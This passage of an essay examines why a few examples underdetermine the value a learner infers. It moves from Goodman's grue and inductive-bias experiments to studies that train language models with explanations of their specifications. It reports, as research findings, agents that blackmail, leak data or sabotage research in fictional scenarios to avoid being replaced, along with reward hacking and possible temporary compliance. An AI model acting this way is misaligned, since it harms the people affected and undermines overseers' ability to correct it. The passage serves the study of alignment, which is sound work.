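
The robot in the burrito is an extreme case of a general problem. Any finite set of examples fits many values, which differ on at least some new cases. The examples therefore can't show which value the teacher meant. Among the values that fit, the learner's choice depends only on its inductive bias. On this view, a teacher who has checked a learner on the examples still knows little about what it will do in boundary cases.

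A child could conclude from the three lessons in tact that one should avoid embarrassing people, or that one should leave strangers alone and help people one knows. Both conclusions fit because the person on the bus was a stranger, while the spinach lesson involved a friend and the cake lesson involved an uncle. But if the child then notices that a stranger's skirt has caught in her tights, the child would quietly tell her under the first value and say nothing under the second.

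### Counting the values that fit

The teacher who labelled nine remarks as tactful or tactless left the other seven of the 16 possible remarks unlabelled. Each of those seven could be either, so 2⁷, or 128, ways of sorting the 16 remarks fit the teacher's labels. The true but unasked, blunt and public remark (1000) is tactful in 64 of them and tactless in the other 64, and the same is true of each of the other six. A learner who gave all 128 equal weight would see a 50% chance that any given unlabelled remark was tactful. One more label would leave 64 ways of sorting the remarks, but the chance would still be 50% for each of the six remarks without a label.

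In the earlier example of 3,000 transcripts and 30 features, the number of candidates left is 2 raised to a power of more than a billion.

The count shows that any learner who does better than 50% on new cases favored some of these candidates over others before seeing the examples. It doesn't show that a learner will go wrong, because nearly all of the candidates are arbitrary lists that nobody would call a value.

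### Green emeralds and smiling faces

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman made the argument famous with an invented colour word. For some future time *t*, an object is "grue" if someone observes it before *t* and it is green, or if nobody observes it before *t* and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green and therefore also grue. Someone who generalizes from "green" expects the first emerald examined after *t* to be green, but someone who generalizes from "grue" expects it to be blue.

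According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), the lesson is that anyone who learns by induction must separate the predicates that support generalization from those that don't. Finding a principled way to do this is hard. Speaks (2006), in *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, groups the attempts under three headings: excluding words that refer to a time or place, restricting how a word may be defined, and allowing only natural properties. The problem with the first is that someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would have to mention *t* to define "green". Goodman's own answer was that "green" is better entrenched, because people have generalized from it many times before. On this view, the right generalization depends on the learner's history as well as on the emeralds.

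Some values have the same structure as grue but are more plausible. Developers can label an answer as honest only if they can check it. "Be honest" and "be honest when someone can check" therefore fit all their correctly labelled examples equally well, and differ only on cases they can't check.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, applied the argument to machine values in his 2008 essay "Magical Categories". He was replying to a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard. Hibbard had suggested that simple machines could learn to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and that designers could then build what those machines learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiling faces. Hibbard answered that a superintelligent machine would hardly miss a distinction that is trivial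 to people.

Yudkowsky responded that telling two pictures apart is different from knowing which difference matters. In his example, the training set contains smiles labelled positive, and frowns, cats, a boat and a car labelled negative. A molecule-sized smiling face is neither a human smile nor anything on the negative list, so a learner can classify it either way without contradicting any label.

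He also gave an argument that doesn't depend on counting. Labels carry no information about considerations that played no part in the labeler's judgment. Someone sorting pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece would never have to think about a patient on life support with severe brain damage, so even a perfect learner couldn't tell from those labels whether switching off the machine is murder. This argument seems stronger than the first for boundary cases, since many of them are hard because they involve a consideration that the clear cases didn't. A learner can get such a case right only if it already weighs the new consideration as the teacher would.

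### The reply that learners are not neutral

The usual reply is that no real learner treats all hypotheses as equal. Yudkowsky agreed and said that almost everything depends on inductive bias, but he expected a machine's bias to fit human purposes poorly. Critics think later events show he was too pessimistic. His example of an absurd plan was to create a chess player by training a neural network on winning and losing games, but strong chess programs now rely on neural networks trained on positions. One critic also asked a language model about the microscopic smiling faces, and it gave the answer people would want.

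Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he always expected a capable machine to understand what people mean, and that the hard part is getting it to care. His essay partly supports both sides. In it, he describes the real problem as communicating where a category's boundaries lie, and the model's answer is some evidence that this is easier than he thought. But he also imagines a machine that has learned exactly what Hibbard means by a smile and then wires people's faces into permanent smiles. The critic's test was also easy, because people don't disagree about microscopic smiling faces and the essay may well have been in the model's training data.

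The reply weakens the argument from counting, since a model trained on human writing has presumably picked up a bias toward categories that people use. But a few lessons can fit several of those categories, as with embarrassment and strangers, so a teacher still needs to know which one the learner is most likely to infer. Researchers can't simply determine this from a model's design. As recently as November 2026, *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* listed characterizing inductive biases as future work and noted that matching a training method to a dataset still depends largely on trial and error. Researchers can instead give a learner examples that leave a question open and see how it answers.

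### A test for inductive bias

Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, designed such a test for neural networks, based on experiments with people. It was meant to separate two preferences that are easy to confuse. A learner may pick up one feature more easily than another, such as shape rather than colour. It may also tend to judge either by as few features as possible or by overall similarity.

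Their illustration uses coloured shapes with invented names. The learner has to work out that green objects are "daxes" and purple ones are "feps", whatever their shape. Three learners see different training objects, then each names a green circle, which none of them has seen before. The last column of the table shows the results of the exemplar formula, in which each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.2 and each training object counts once.

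| Condition | Training objects | Rule-based learner | Exemplar model, P(dax) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | green diamond (dax), purple circle (fep) | dax or fep, depending on the feature it uses | 0.50 |
| Zero-shot | green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep) | dax | 0.83 |
| Partial exposure | green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep), purple circle (fep) | dax | 0.45 |

The cue-conflict condition uses *confounded examples*, in which the intended feature always occurs together with an unintended one. Here colour and shape predict the name equally well, so the learner's answer shows which it prefers. Dasgupta and colleagues expected most people to say "fep", because people tend to apply an object's name to other objects of a similar shape.

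In the zero-shot condition, every training object is a diamond, so only colour can explain the names. A learner would answer "dax" whether it used a rule or overall similarity. This condition is a baseline for whether the learner can pick up colour at all and apply it to a shape it has never seen.

The partial-exposure condition adds a purple circle. A rule-based learner has now seen feps of both shapes, so it treats shape as irrelevant and still labels the green circle "dax". A learner that relies on overall similarity is close to undecided, because the green circle matches the green diamond in colour and the purple circle in shape.

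The researchers turned these comparisons into two measures, both based on how often the learner classifies the new combination correctly:

feature preference = accuracy in cue conflict − 0.5

reliance on overall similarity = accuracy in zero-shot − accuracy in partial exposure

The second measure is zero for a purely rule-based learner. If we treat the figures in the table as accuracies, it is 0.38 for the exemplar model.

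The same design works for tact if green stands for kind, purple for harsh, diamonds for private and circles for public. A child in the partial-exposure condition has learned that a kind private remark is tactful and that harsh remarks are tactless both in private and in public. The child is then tested on a kind public remark. A child who has learned the rule that kind remarks are tactful will approve of it, but a child who compares it with remembered remarks will hesitate, because the only public remark in the lessons was tactless.

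Dasgupta and colleagues found that the neural networks of the time had strong feature preferences and relied heavily on overall similarity. In one experiment, a small network learned to sort film reviews into positive and negative, and the unintended feature was whether the review contained the word "film". In cue conflict, the network classified 19.7% of the test reviews correctly, so it followed the word about four times out of five. It classified 84% correctly in the zero-shot condition but 30.1% in partial exposure. The network could classify reviews by sentiment when they contained an unfamiliar word, but it no longer did so reliably once that word had appeared in reviews of the opposite sentiment.

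Larger networks trained on photographs of celebrities behaved similarly. They relied on overall similarity even when two features were equally easy to learn, and this reliance didn't vary with the size of the network. As a result, extra data sometimes made the networks worse. One network identified blond men as men 60% of the time when its training set included photographs of blond women, and 75% of the time when those photographs were removed. A correlation between hair colour and sex doesn't fully explain such results, because the effect largely disappeared with other training sets that had the same correlation but different combinations of features.

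### Examples in a prompt and examples in training

These networks were trained from scratch and learned by updating their weights. A language model can also learn from examples in its prompt, where its bias may be different.

Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, applied the partial-exposure test to transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. Small transformers trained from scratch on artificial data followed rules completely when they had stored the examples in their weights. When the examples were in their input, they relied on overall similarity and gave the two labels equally often. The researchers then gave a 70-billion-parameter language model a prompt containing colour and shape words with nonsense labels, and the model partly followed rules. Smaller models did so less, and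 a one-billion-parameter model relied almost entirely on similarity.

Chan and colleagues suggested that training on language, which is full of rules, teaches large models to look for rules in a prompt. In support, they made a small transformer rule-based by first training it on problems that required rules. They didn't test what the large model would learn through its weights. Their small transformers had the opposite bias from the networks that Dasgupta and colleagues had trained. The bias seems to depend on the architecture and on earlier training, so there may be no general answer for neural networks.

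Later studies compared the two ways of learning on other kinds of generalization. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts either in its prompt or through fine-tuning. One dataset gave the names of fictional celebrities before their descriptions, and the model then had to name each celebrity from the description. It was almost perfect with the whole dataset in its prompt. After fine-tuning, it was almost always wrong because it chose names that had appeared as answers in training. *The Reversal Curse* (2023) had also found that GPT-3 family models could reverse such statements in their prompts with 97% to 100% accuracy.

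In-context learning also did better on syllogisms, such as working out that all troff are yomp from the statements that all troff are glon and all glon are yomp. But the advantage was minimal when the training data gave only one fact about a category, the larger category it belonged to, and the model had to infer the rest. Lampinen and colleagues improved fine-tuning by having a model spell out what followed from the training data and adding those inferences to the dataset. A developer could try the same with a value by having the model write out what a few examples imply for other situations. But those implications would reflect the model's own inductive bias, so the developer would still need to check the ones near the boundary.

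The researchers tested only one model, on invented facts, many of them made of nonsense words. More recent work by Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, found no such advantage. They taught 18 open models artificial languages from up to 1,024 example strings of symbols, then tested whether the models gave grammatical strings a higher probability than slightly altered, ungrammatical ones. Fine-tuning worked better than in-context learning on new strings from the same language. On different languages the two methods did equally well, and both succeeded only when the new language was close to the one in the examples. The two methods ranked strings similarly when the models had only partly learned a language, but their rankings differed more as the models became proficient.

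Changes to a model's weights also do not reliably produce the intended generalization. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) examines methods that change a single fact in a model. For example, an edit that gives a person a new employer fits the intended rule, to name the new employer when someone asks where the person works. It also fits a cruder rule, to name the new employer whenever the person comes up. A widely used method called MEMIT led the model to learn the cruder kind of rule.

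None of these experiments taught a model a value. Together, they suggest that a model may generalize differently from the same examples depending on whether they appear in its prompt or its training data, and that neither method always leads to better generalization.

### A value tied to a surface trait

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applied the cue-conflict idea to values. In one of its examples, a user chooses between two AI legal assistants four times. One assistant avoids harm and sends frequent updates, while the other corrects past errors and reports only when necessary. The user prefers the first every time. The model then has to predict whether the user will choose a new assistant that avoids harm but rarely reports or one that corrects errors and reports often.

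The benchmark uses 11 values. Six come from the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of basic moral duties, such as honesty and not harming others, and five from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of values, such as respect for tradition. The surface traits come from 20 pairs of opposites that people had rated as shallow, fairly neutral and widely applicable. The researchers combined values and traits in 400 ways across eight areas, including healthcare, finance and education. They tested each combination on ten questions with each of three numbers of examples, which makes 12,000 prompts per model.

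Across 104,725 usable answers, nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta chose the option that matched the value 30% of the time, and every model scored below 50%. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones overall, although the smaller model scored higher in only three of the five direct comparisons. The value being tested mattered more than model size. Models followed respect for tradition 51% of the time and concern for everyone's welfare 42% of the time, while honesty was among the values they followed least often.

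The researchers also tried two other prompts on a sample of 1,302 questions. In one, they told the model to follow the user's underlying values if those conflicted with shallow preferences. In the other, they asked it to think step by step and write a 50-word rationale before answering.

| Model | Original prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Told to follow values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40% | 37% | 44% |
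| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 34% | 30% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24% | 19% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 23% | 21% | 27% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35% | 21% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 20% | 29% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 23% | 28% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 23% | 25% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37% | 30% | 36% |

Across all the models, the instruction raised the share to 33%, and step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 25%. The written rationales often mentioned the surface traits, so the researchers suspect that reasoning drew more attention to those traits.

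### Whether the models were wrong

With the original prompt, neither answer is strictly wrong, even if a score below 50% looks like a failure. The user's choices fit a concern about harm and a liking for updates equally well. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that their perfect confound is a worst case, and that predicting the option with the value isn't always reasonable. The person choosing a legal assistant may really care about updates. The choice is also less obvious because the values compete, and most people want an assistant that both avoids harm and corrects its errors.

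The human checks establish that the values are recognizable in the text, but not what a good score would be. In one check, 20 people were told which value a user preferred and asked which option the user would choose. They picked the expected option in 91% of 200 trials. In another, 21 people chose which of two options expressed a given combination of value and trait, and they were right 98% of the time. Language models scored 95% and 99% on the same tasks. But nobody showed people the confounded choices and asked them to predict the next one, so people might also have followed the value in only 30% of cases.

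The result with the explicit instruction is stronger evidence of a weakness in the models. When a prompt says to follow underlying values, the question has a better answer, provided that the model can tell which feature is the value. People could usually tell values from traits when the researchers gave them definitions. They rated pairs of values and pairs of the selected traits, and put about nine in ten on the correct side, excluding neutral ratings. Even with the instruction, the models followed the value only a third of the time. They did well when the researchers named the value, so they seem to have trouble inferring it from a person's choices. However, the prompt with the instruction allowed only "Option A" or "Option B" as an answer, and the researchers didn't combine the instruction with written reasoning.

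The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, several generations ago, and nobody appears to have published results for newer ones. The benchmark tested only learning from examples in a prompt, and Ashkinaze and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning could teach a model to generalize the value. The 30% figure is therefore good evidence about how those nine models resolved a particular ambiguity, but weak evidence about current models.

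### Why more examples did not help

The models' scores hardly changed with the number of examples. They were 31% with the smallest set, of four or five examples, and 30% with both 20 and 40. Bayes' rule explains why we might expect this. If a choice has the same probability *p* whether the user cares about the value or the trait, then after *n* choices

odds of value to trait = prior odds × (p/p)ⁿ = prior odds

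A learner who starts out thinking the value is 30% likely to be the reason should still think so after 40 examples. On this reading, the benchmark measured what the models expected of users before seeing the examples, as the underdetermination argument predicts.

More examples can help when some of them rule out the wrong explanation. *MatheMagic* (2025) gave models arithmetic problems with altered rules that they had to infer from solved examples. GPT-5 improved steadily up to about 32 examples. Some test questions had the same answer under the altered rules as under ordinary arithmetic, but with 512 examples in the prompt, 93.8% of those questions came with at least one example that contradicted ordinary arithmetic. GPT-5 is a newer model that reasons before it answers, so the type of example may not fully explain the different result.

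In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and confounded examples can teach it a goal that its designers didn't intend. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the player runs past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents often ran past it to the end, still avoiding the obstacles skilfully. This failure is called *goal misgeneralization*, because the agent keeps its abilities in the new situation but uses them to pursue the unintended goal.

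Varying the examples helped. When the researchers placed the coin at random in even a small share of the training levels, the agents became much more likely to go for it. The researchers could do this easily because they already knew that the coin's position was the confounding feature. But a parent teaching tact may not notice that the lessons only warned against comments about a stranger.

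## The view that examples must come with reasons

A parent can prevent this mistake by explaining why the remark on the bus was rude. A child who hears that it humiliated the stranger is unlikely to conclude that people should leave strangers alone, and will quietly tell a woman that her skirt has caught in her tights. On this view, examples teach a value reliably only if the learner also knows why each one is right, because the learner can then ask whether the same reason applies to a case the examples don't cover.

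People who hold this view agree that examples alone don't determine a value, but they expect explanations to settle much of what the examples leave open. Some AI developers now rely partly on this assumption when they train models. Psychologists had already made a similar argument about ordinary concepts.

### What holds a concept together

In 1985 Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin, who had helped develop the original exemplar model, published "The Role of Theories in Conceptual Coherence". They asked why some sets of things make sensible categories and others don't. They objected to the usual answer, that the members of a sensible category resemble one another, because any two things share an unlimited number of features. A plum and a lawnmower, for example, both weigh less than 10,000 kilograms, and neither can hear well. They seem unalike only because we already ignore such features. People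 also weight the same features differently in different tasks, so two things have no single degree of similarity. Murphy and Medin concluded that similarity is at least as much a result of having a concept as a cause of it.

In their account, people's theories determine which features matter. They used "theory" loosely, for any set of beliefs about how things in some area are connected. One of their examples is a party guest who jumps into a swimming pool fully dressed. People may well decide that he is drunk, since that would explain what he did, although few would list jumping into pools as a feature of drunk people.

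An explanation can have this effect even within a similarity model. In the partial-exposure version of the tact lessons, the exemplar formula gave a kind public remark a 45% chance of being tactful. Suppose the parent gives no new example but explains that the harshness was the problem, and the child stops paying attention to who was listening. The kind public remark now matches the kind private one fully and differs from each of the two harsh ones in one feature, so its chance of being tactful rises to 1 ÷ (1 + 0.2 + 0.2), or 71%.

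AI researchers built programs around a similar idea in the 1980s and called the method explanation-based learning. Such a program used background knowledge to prove that a single example belonged to its category, then discarded every feature the proof didn't use. Given a cup, it might prove that a person could lift the object because it was light and had a handle, and that it would stand because its base was flat. The proof didn't use the cup's colour, so the program didn't use colour to classify later cups. One example was enough because the program already contained almost all the relevant knowledge, and a program with gaps in its knowledge couldn't complete the proof. Similarly, an explanation about humiliation only helps a child who can tell what humiliates people.

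One criticism of Murphy and Medin is that they conflated separate questions, such as what makes a concept useful and what determines which things fall under it. The difference matters for boundary cases because a child who knows why tact is important may see what the three lessons have in common but still not know whether a comforting falsehood is tactful.

### Why Anthropic explains its rules

A *model specification*, or constitution, is a document that describes how a developer wants a model to behave and sometimes why. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a new one in January 2026 to replace a list of standalone principles. The announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, justifies the change on the grounds that a model that has to use judgment in many unfamiliar situations needs to understand why the company wants it to behave in certain ways.

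Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude's Constitution*, weigh rules against judgment. Clear rules make a model more predictable and harder to manipulate into behaving badly, and they make violations easier to spot. But rules often fail to anticipate a situation, and following them rigidly may do harm where they no longer serve their purpose. Good judgment can adapt to such cases, though it is harder to predict and evaluate. Askell and Carlsmith think firm rules make most sense where mistakes would be very serious, where a model's judgment may not be robust enough, or where a lack of firm commitments would invite manipulation. They try to explain the rules they impose, and want Claude to understand its situation well enough to construct the same rules itself.

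Anthropic gives two reasons for this approach. First, Claude is highly capable, so Anthropic can trust its judgment much as people trust an experienced professional's. Second, training a model on even a narrow behaviour often changes its broader understanding of what it is. If a developer teaches a model always to recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional topic, even when this doesn't serve the person, the model might infer that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person's needs, and carry that attitude into other conversations. The rule is consistent with both self-protection and concern for the person, so without an explanation the model could infer either motive.

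Askell and Carlsmith present the point about generalization as Anthropic's current understanding. Other developers combine rules and reasons differently. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, for instance, describes a specification that covers both background values and explicit, legible rules. Until recently, developers had little experimental evidence about which approach generalizes better.

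### Two explanations for the same cheeses

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations can determine what a model learns from ambiguous examples. The team, from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, added a stage between a model's main training and its fine-tuning on demonstrations. In this stage, the model trains on a large, varied collection of synthetic documents that discuss its specification. The documents are meant to teach the model the content of the specification and the reasons for it, and the demonstrations are meant to teach it to act accordingly.

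In the simplest experiment, the demonstrations only expressed preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. An assistant might have these preferences because it favours affordable things or American things, or for no further reason. Li and colleagues wrote one specification for affordability and another for favouring American things, and trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, on documents about each. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese preferences.

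The two copies generalized differently. The copy that had read about affordability consistently preferred the more affordable items in areas such as art, transport and fashion. The copy that had read about American values endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies that had read the documents but were not trained on cheese showed the intended value less than copies given both.

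Bayes' rule may explain why the documents and the demonstrations might work better together. Suppose a learner is 90% confident that an assistant has neither value, and gives each value 5%. The documents make affordability nine times as likely as American values, but they don't convince the learner that the assistant has either value. If each cheese choice has a probability of 0.9 when the assistant has either value and 0.5 when it has neither, ten choices multiply the odds of each value against neither by (0.9 ÷ 0.5)¹⁰, or about 357. These figures are invented, but they show how the choices can convince the learner that the assistant has one of the values, while the documents make affordability the more likely one.

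| What the learner has seen | Affordability | American values | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| Ten cheese choices | 49% | 49% | 2% |
| Documents about affordability | 9% | 1% | 90% |
| Both | 88% | 10% | 2% |

The learner infers from the cheese choices that some value is involved, and the documents determine which one. More choices could never identify the value, for the same reason that 40 examples worked no better than four in the Deep Value Benchmark.

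The cheese experiment is good evidence that an explanation can resolve this kind of ambiguity. But the test cases were easy for a model that knew the value, because there is little doubt about which of two items is more affordable. The experiment doesn't show how such a model would judge a painting that costs little to buy but a lot to keep.

### Conversations that changed how agents behaved

Li and colleagues also tested the method on AI agents, which use tools such as email to carry out tasks. In each test, the model works as a company's email agent and discovers that the company may replace it. It can prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger. The demonstrations were conversations with a single reply, so they looked nothing like the tests. The specification explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why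 reasoning that the end justifies the means can fail. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence.

The researchers compared the method with fine-tuning on demonstrations that included written reasoning. The table shows how often two of Alibaba's Qwen models behaved harmfully.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None of the additional training | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
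| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the demonstrations alone came close to the combined result. The combination beat demonstrations with reasoning even when its own demonstrations had no reasoning, so the model must have learned something useful from the documents.

What the model learned is less certain. In a discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, one reader argued that a model should learn about its specification before it has any concept of itself. Otherwise, the reader said, it might take the documents as a sign of what its developers want to see and comply only for the time being. One of the researchers replied that they normally train on the documents first, but that in the agent tests they started with models already trained as assistants. We can't tell from low rates of misconduct whether those models understood the documents this way.

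Anthropic found a similar pattern in Claude Sonnet 4, one of its commercial models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the model and measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed a colleague in fictional scenarios. They first generated about 10,000 transcripts of very similar scenarios and trained the model on those in which the assistant did nothing wrong. Misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%.

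The researchers then generated new responses to the same kind of scenario, adding an instruction that encouraged the assistant to think about its values. They removed the instruction before training and again kept only transcripts in which the assistant behaved well. The assistant therefore made the same decision in both datasets, but the new responses discussed why the harmful option was wrong, while the earlier ones often analysed the situation without doing so. The best version of this dataset cut misconduct to about 3%. Some of these comparisons were repeated with 8,000 transcripts in each dataset and gave similar results, so the number of transcripts doesn't explain the difference.

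Their most efficient dataset instead consisted of conversations in which a user facing an ethical dilemma asks the assistant for advice and gets a thoughtful answer in line with the constitution. The assistant never has to resist a temptation of its own in these conversations, but three million tokens (roughly, pieces of words) of them reduced misconduct as much as about 85 million tokens of the near-test scenarios.

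| Additional training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Near-test scenarios, good behaviour | about 30 million | 15% |
| Near-test scenarios, good behaviour and ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more scenarios | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Ethical advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

Kutasov and colleagues also ran a broader automated assessment of many kinds of misbehaviour that the scenarios didn't cover. Training on examples similar to the test scenarios did not improve results on it, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. A developer who looked only at the blackmail scenarios would have thought the two datasets equally good.

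The quality of the advice mattered a lot. In the last step of producing it, a model compared each answer with the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit. Without this step, misconduct was 19%, barely lower than with no additional training. This supports the idea that a model learns from the content of an explanation and not just from seeing one. However, the rewriting may have changed what the assistant advised as well as the reasons it gave, so we can't attribute the whole difference to better reasons.

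### When a model knows the reasons but doesn't act on them

Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports mixed results from similar methods on Gemini 3 Flash. Fine-tuning on demonstrations improved all four safety tests, and training on documents beforehand improved most of them. But the researchers spent weeks getting no benefit from the documents, and their early models could name the desired traits without reliably showing them in conversation. The document that worked best also explained how to trade the traits off against one another and when not to follow them. The team suspects that this helped, but didn't test it separately.

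OpenAI found even less benefit. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a model trained on 230,000 documents in which fictional AIs choose the better action, with explanations of why they avoided the alternative. After further training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, the model behaved no better as an agent than one trained on stories about AIs choosing the worse action. The training included neither OpenAI's specification nor later demonstrations of good behaviour, so the result mainly counts against explanations without examples. Even for those, the evidence is mixed. Kutasov and colleagues cut blackmail from 65% to 19% using documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, followed by ordinary conversations. They don't fully understand why the stories helped, and think any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have been enough.

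The clearest failure came when the explanation contradicted something the model had already learned. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, studied reward hacking, in which a model passes a task's automatic checks without doing the task. Models that learn to cheat like this can start behaving badly in unrelated situations, a form of *emergent misalignment* (broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples). Using a prompt during training that describes the cheating as acceptable can prevent this spread. To test whether they could teach the model this explanation in advance, Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way for developers to find flaws in their tests.

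The model seemed to accept the explanation and kept defending it when challenged in a debate. But once it had learned to cheat, it behaved worse than models that had never read the documents. Its average misalignment score ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for those models. When the researchers instead put the explanation in the training prompts of a model that hadn't read the documents, cheating did not lead to broader misconduct.

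A second set of documents had the intended effect. It described models that cheat as tending to judge actions by their consequences, an association the original model lacked. After a model trained on these documents learned to cheat, it more often judged actions by their consequences when answering ethical questions. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an old one, though they tested only one model and one training environment. If they are right, the cheese experiment was an easy case, because a model has few strong associations with a taste for cream cheese but many with honesty and kindness. A developer whose idea of honesty differs from the usual one may end up with a model that can recite the explanation but still generalizes in the old way.

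### More rules, or more demonstrations

Detailed rules can also help. Li and colleagues compared three specifications built around the same five rules. One stated only the rules, a second added the values and reasons behind them, and a third, as long as the second, divided them into detailed subrules. Both longer versions reduced misconduct in the agent tests. A supporter of explicit rules could fairly argue that the short version failed because it was too short.

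Explanations did help more than subrules in one respect. Some models trained on the bare rules reinterpreted them to justify a harmful action. On Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of such reasoning was 20% with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. On Qwen3-32B, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%. This is roughly what the view predicts, since a rule is harder to use against its purpose when that purpose is stated.

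A developer can also make up for missing documents with more demonstrations. Li and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents, Qwen2.5-32B needed about a fortieth as many demonstrations to reach the same result. But on Qwen3-32B, training on enough demonstrations with written reasoning worked as well as the combined method. Both brought misconduct close to zero, so a harder test might still show a difference between them.

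These experiments used far more than a handful of examples. The documents in the comparisons came to 41 million tokens, and even the smallest successful dataset in *Teaching Claude Why* was about as long as twenty novels. A parent who explains three lessons relies on what the child already understands. The experiments suggest that developers can teach a model to act on reasons, but they don't show that a few reasons would be enough.

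### Why similarity still intrudes

Examples can still influence people who know a rule. In 1991 Scott Allen and Lee Brooks gave people an explicit rule for sorting cartoon animals into "builders" and "diggers", and let them practise it. People made more mistakes on new animals that closely resembled a practice animal from the other category, even though the rule gave the correct answer.

*Ignore Similarity If You Can* (Brumby and Hahn, 2017) describes a stricter test that Ulrike Hahn and colleagues designed in 2010. They told people exactly which three features, such as a cross in the centre, made a drawing a member of category A, and showed them 12 examples. People then judged 96 new drawings. Half resembled the examples, but only in features that the rule didn't mention, and the resemblance didn't help to tell members from non-members. People correctly accepted members that resembled the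 examples 62 milliseconds faster than members that didn't. In another group, who learned after every answer whether it was right, the gap was 114 milliseconds and didn't disappear with practice.

The effect on people's decisions was small, since average error rates stayed between 5% and 9%, but it is hard to explain. Brumby and Hahn tried to reproduce it with a computer model that could either apply the rule or retrieve examples from memory. With feedback, the model came to rely on the rule because its memory was unreliable, and its gap shrank to 34 milliseconds. People, however, apparently kept using the examples. Brumby and Hahn suspect that remembered examples help people find the features the rule mentions.

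This suggestion matters more for values than for drawings. Anyone can check whether a drawing has a cross in the centre, but a child who knows that harsh remarks are tactless still has to recognize harshness, and may do so by comparing a remark with harsh ones heard before. The child's judgments may therefore depend on the examples even after an explanation. However, these experiments gave people rules without reasons, and a reason might help more than a rule does.

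### Do reasons add information?

Reasons might give a learner information that examples can't, or they might be a compact way to supply many more examples. In a small enough world, the two are equivalent. The child who learned to ignore who was listening became 71% confident that a kind public remark was tactful. One kind public remark labelled tactful would have raised that confidence to 83%. Similarly, a rule that settled the seven remarks that the teacher's nine labels left open would have the same effect as seven more labels.

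Nobody can label a billion possible cases, so giving a reason saves a great deal of work. A reason may also apply to cases that nobody would have thought to label. For example, "because it humiliated him" covers a remark accidentally broadcast over a loudspeaker, provided the child can see why a loudspeaker makes things worse. This gives supporters of the view their best answer to the argument that labels carry no information about considerations the labeller never faced. A reason leads the learner to draw on other things it knows, some of which may bear on the new consideration.

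The experiments on language models don't cleanly separate these possibilities, because their explanations contain examples. When Google DeepMind generated a document, the team first decided which trait it should illustrate, what Gemini would do to show it, and why that action showed it. Such a document is partly a third-person demonstration. The amount of text can also differ. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that documents about compassion for animals raised a model's score on a test of compassion to 77%, compared with 40% for questions and answers with similar content. The documents contained about 27 times as many relevant training tokens (5.12 million compared with 0.19 million). The advantage also disappeared after the researchers fine-tuned the models on 5,000 unrelated examples.

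A better experiment would train three copies of a model on the same cases and decisions, plus equal amounts of additional text. One copy would get the correct reasons for the decisions. Another would get the same reasons attached to the wrong cases, so that it saw the vocabulary and style of moral reasoning without the relevance. The third would get more labelled cases instead of reasons, chosen to settle the same questions. The researchers would then test all three on cases that involve a consideration absent from the training text.

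If the copy with further cases did as well as the copy with correct reasons, the reasons would probably have substituted for more examples. If the copy with misplaced reasons did as well, the model would probably have benefited from sounding thoughtful. The copy with correct reasons would have to beat both to show that the model used the content of the reasons. The researchers could also add a copy with different reasons for the same decisions, as in the cheese experiment, and check whether its answers changed accordingly. Kutasov and colleagues held the decisions constant, and Li and colleagues compared reasons with subrules of equal length, but neither team combined all of these controls.

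### Reasons that conflict

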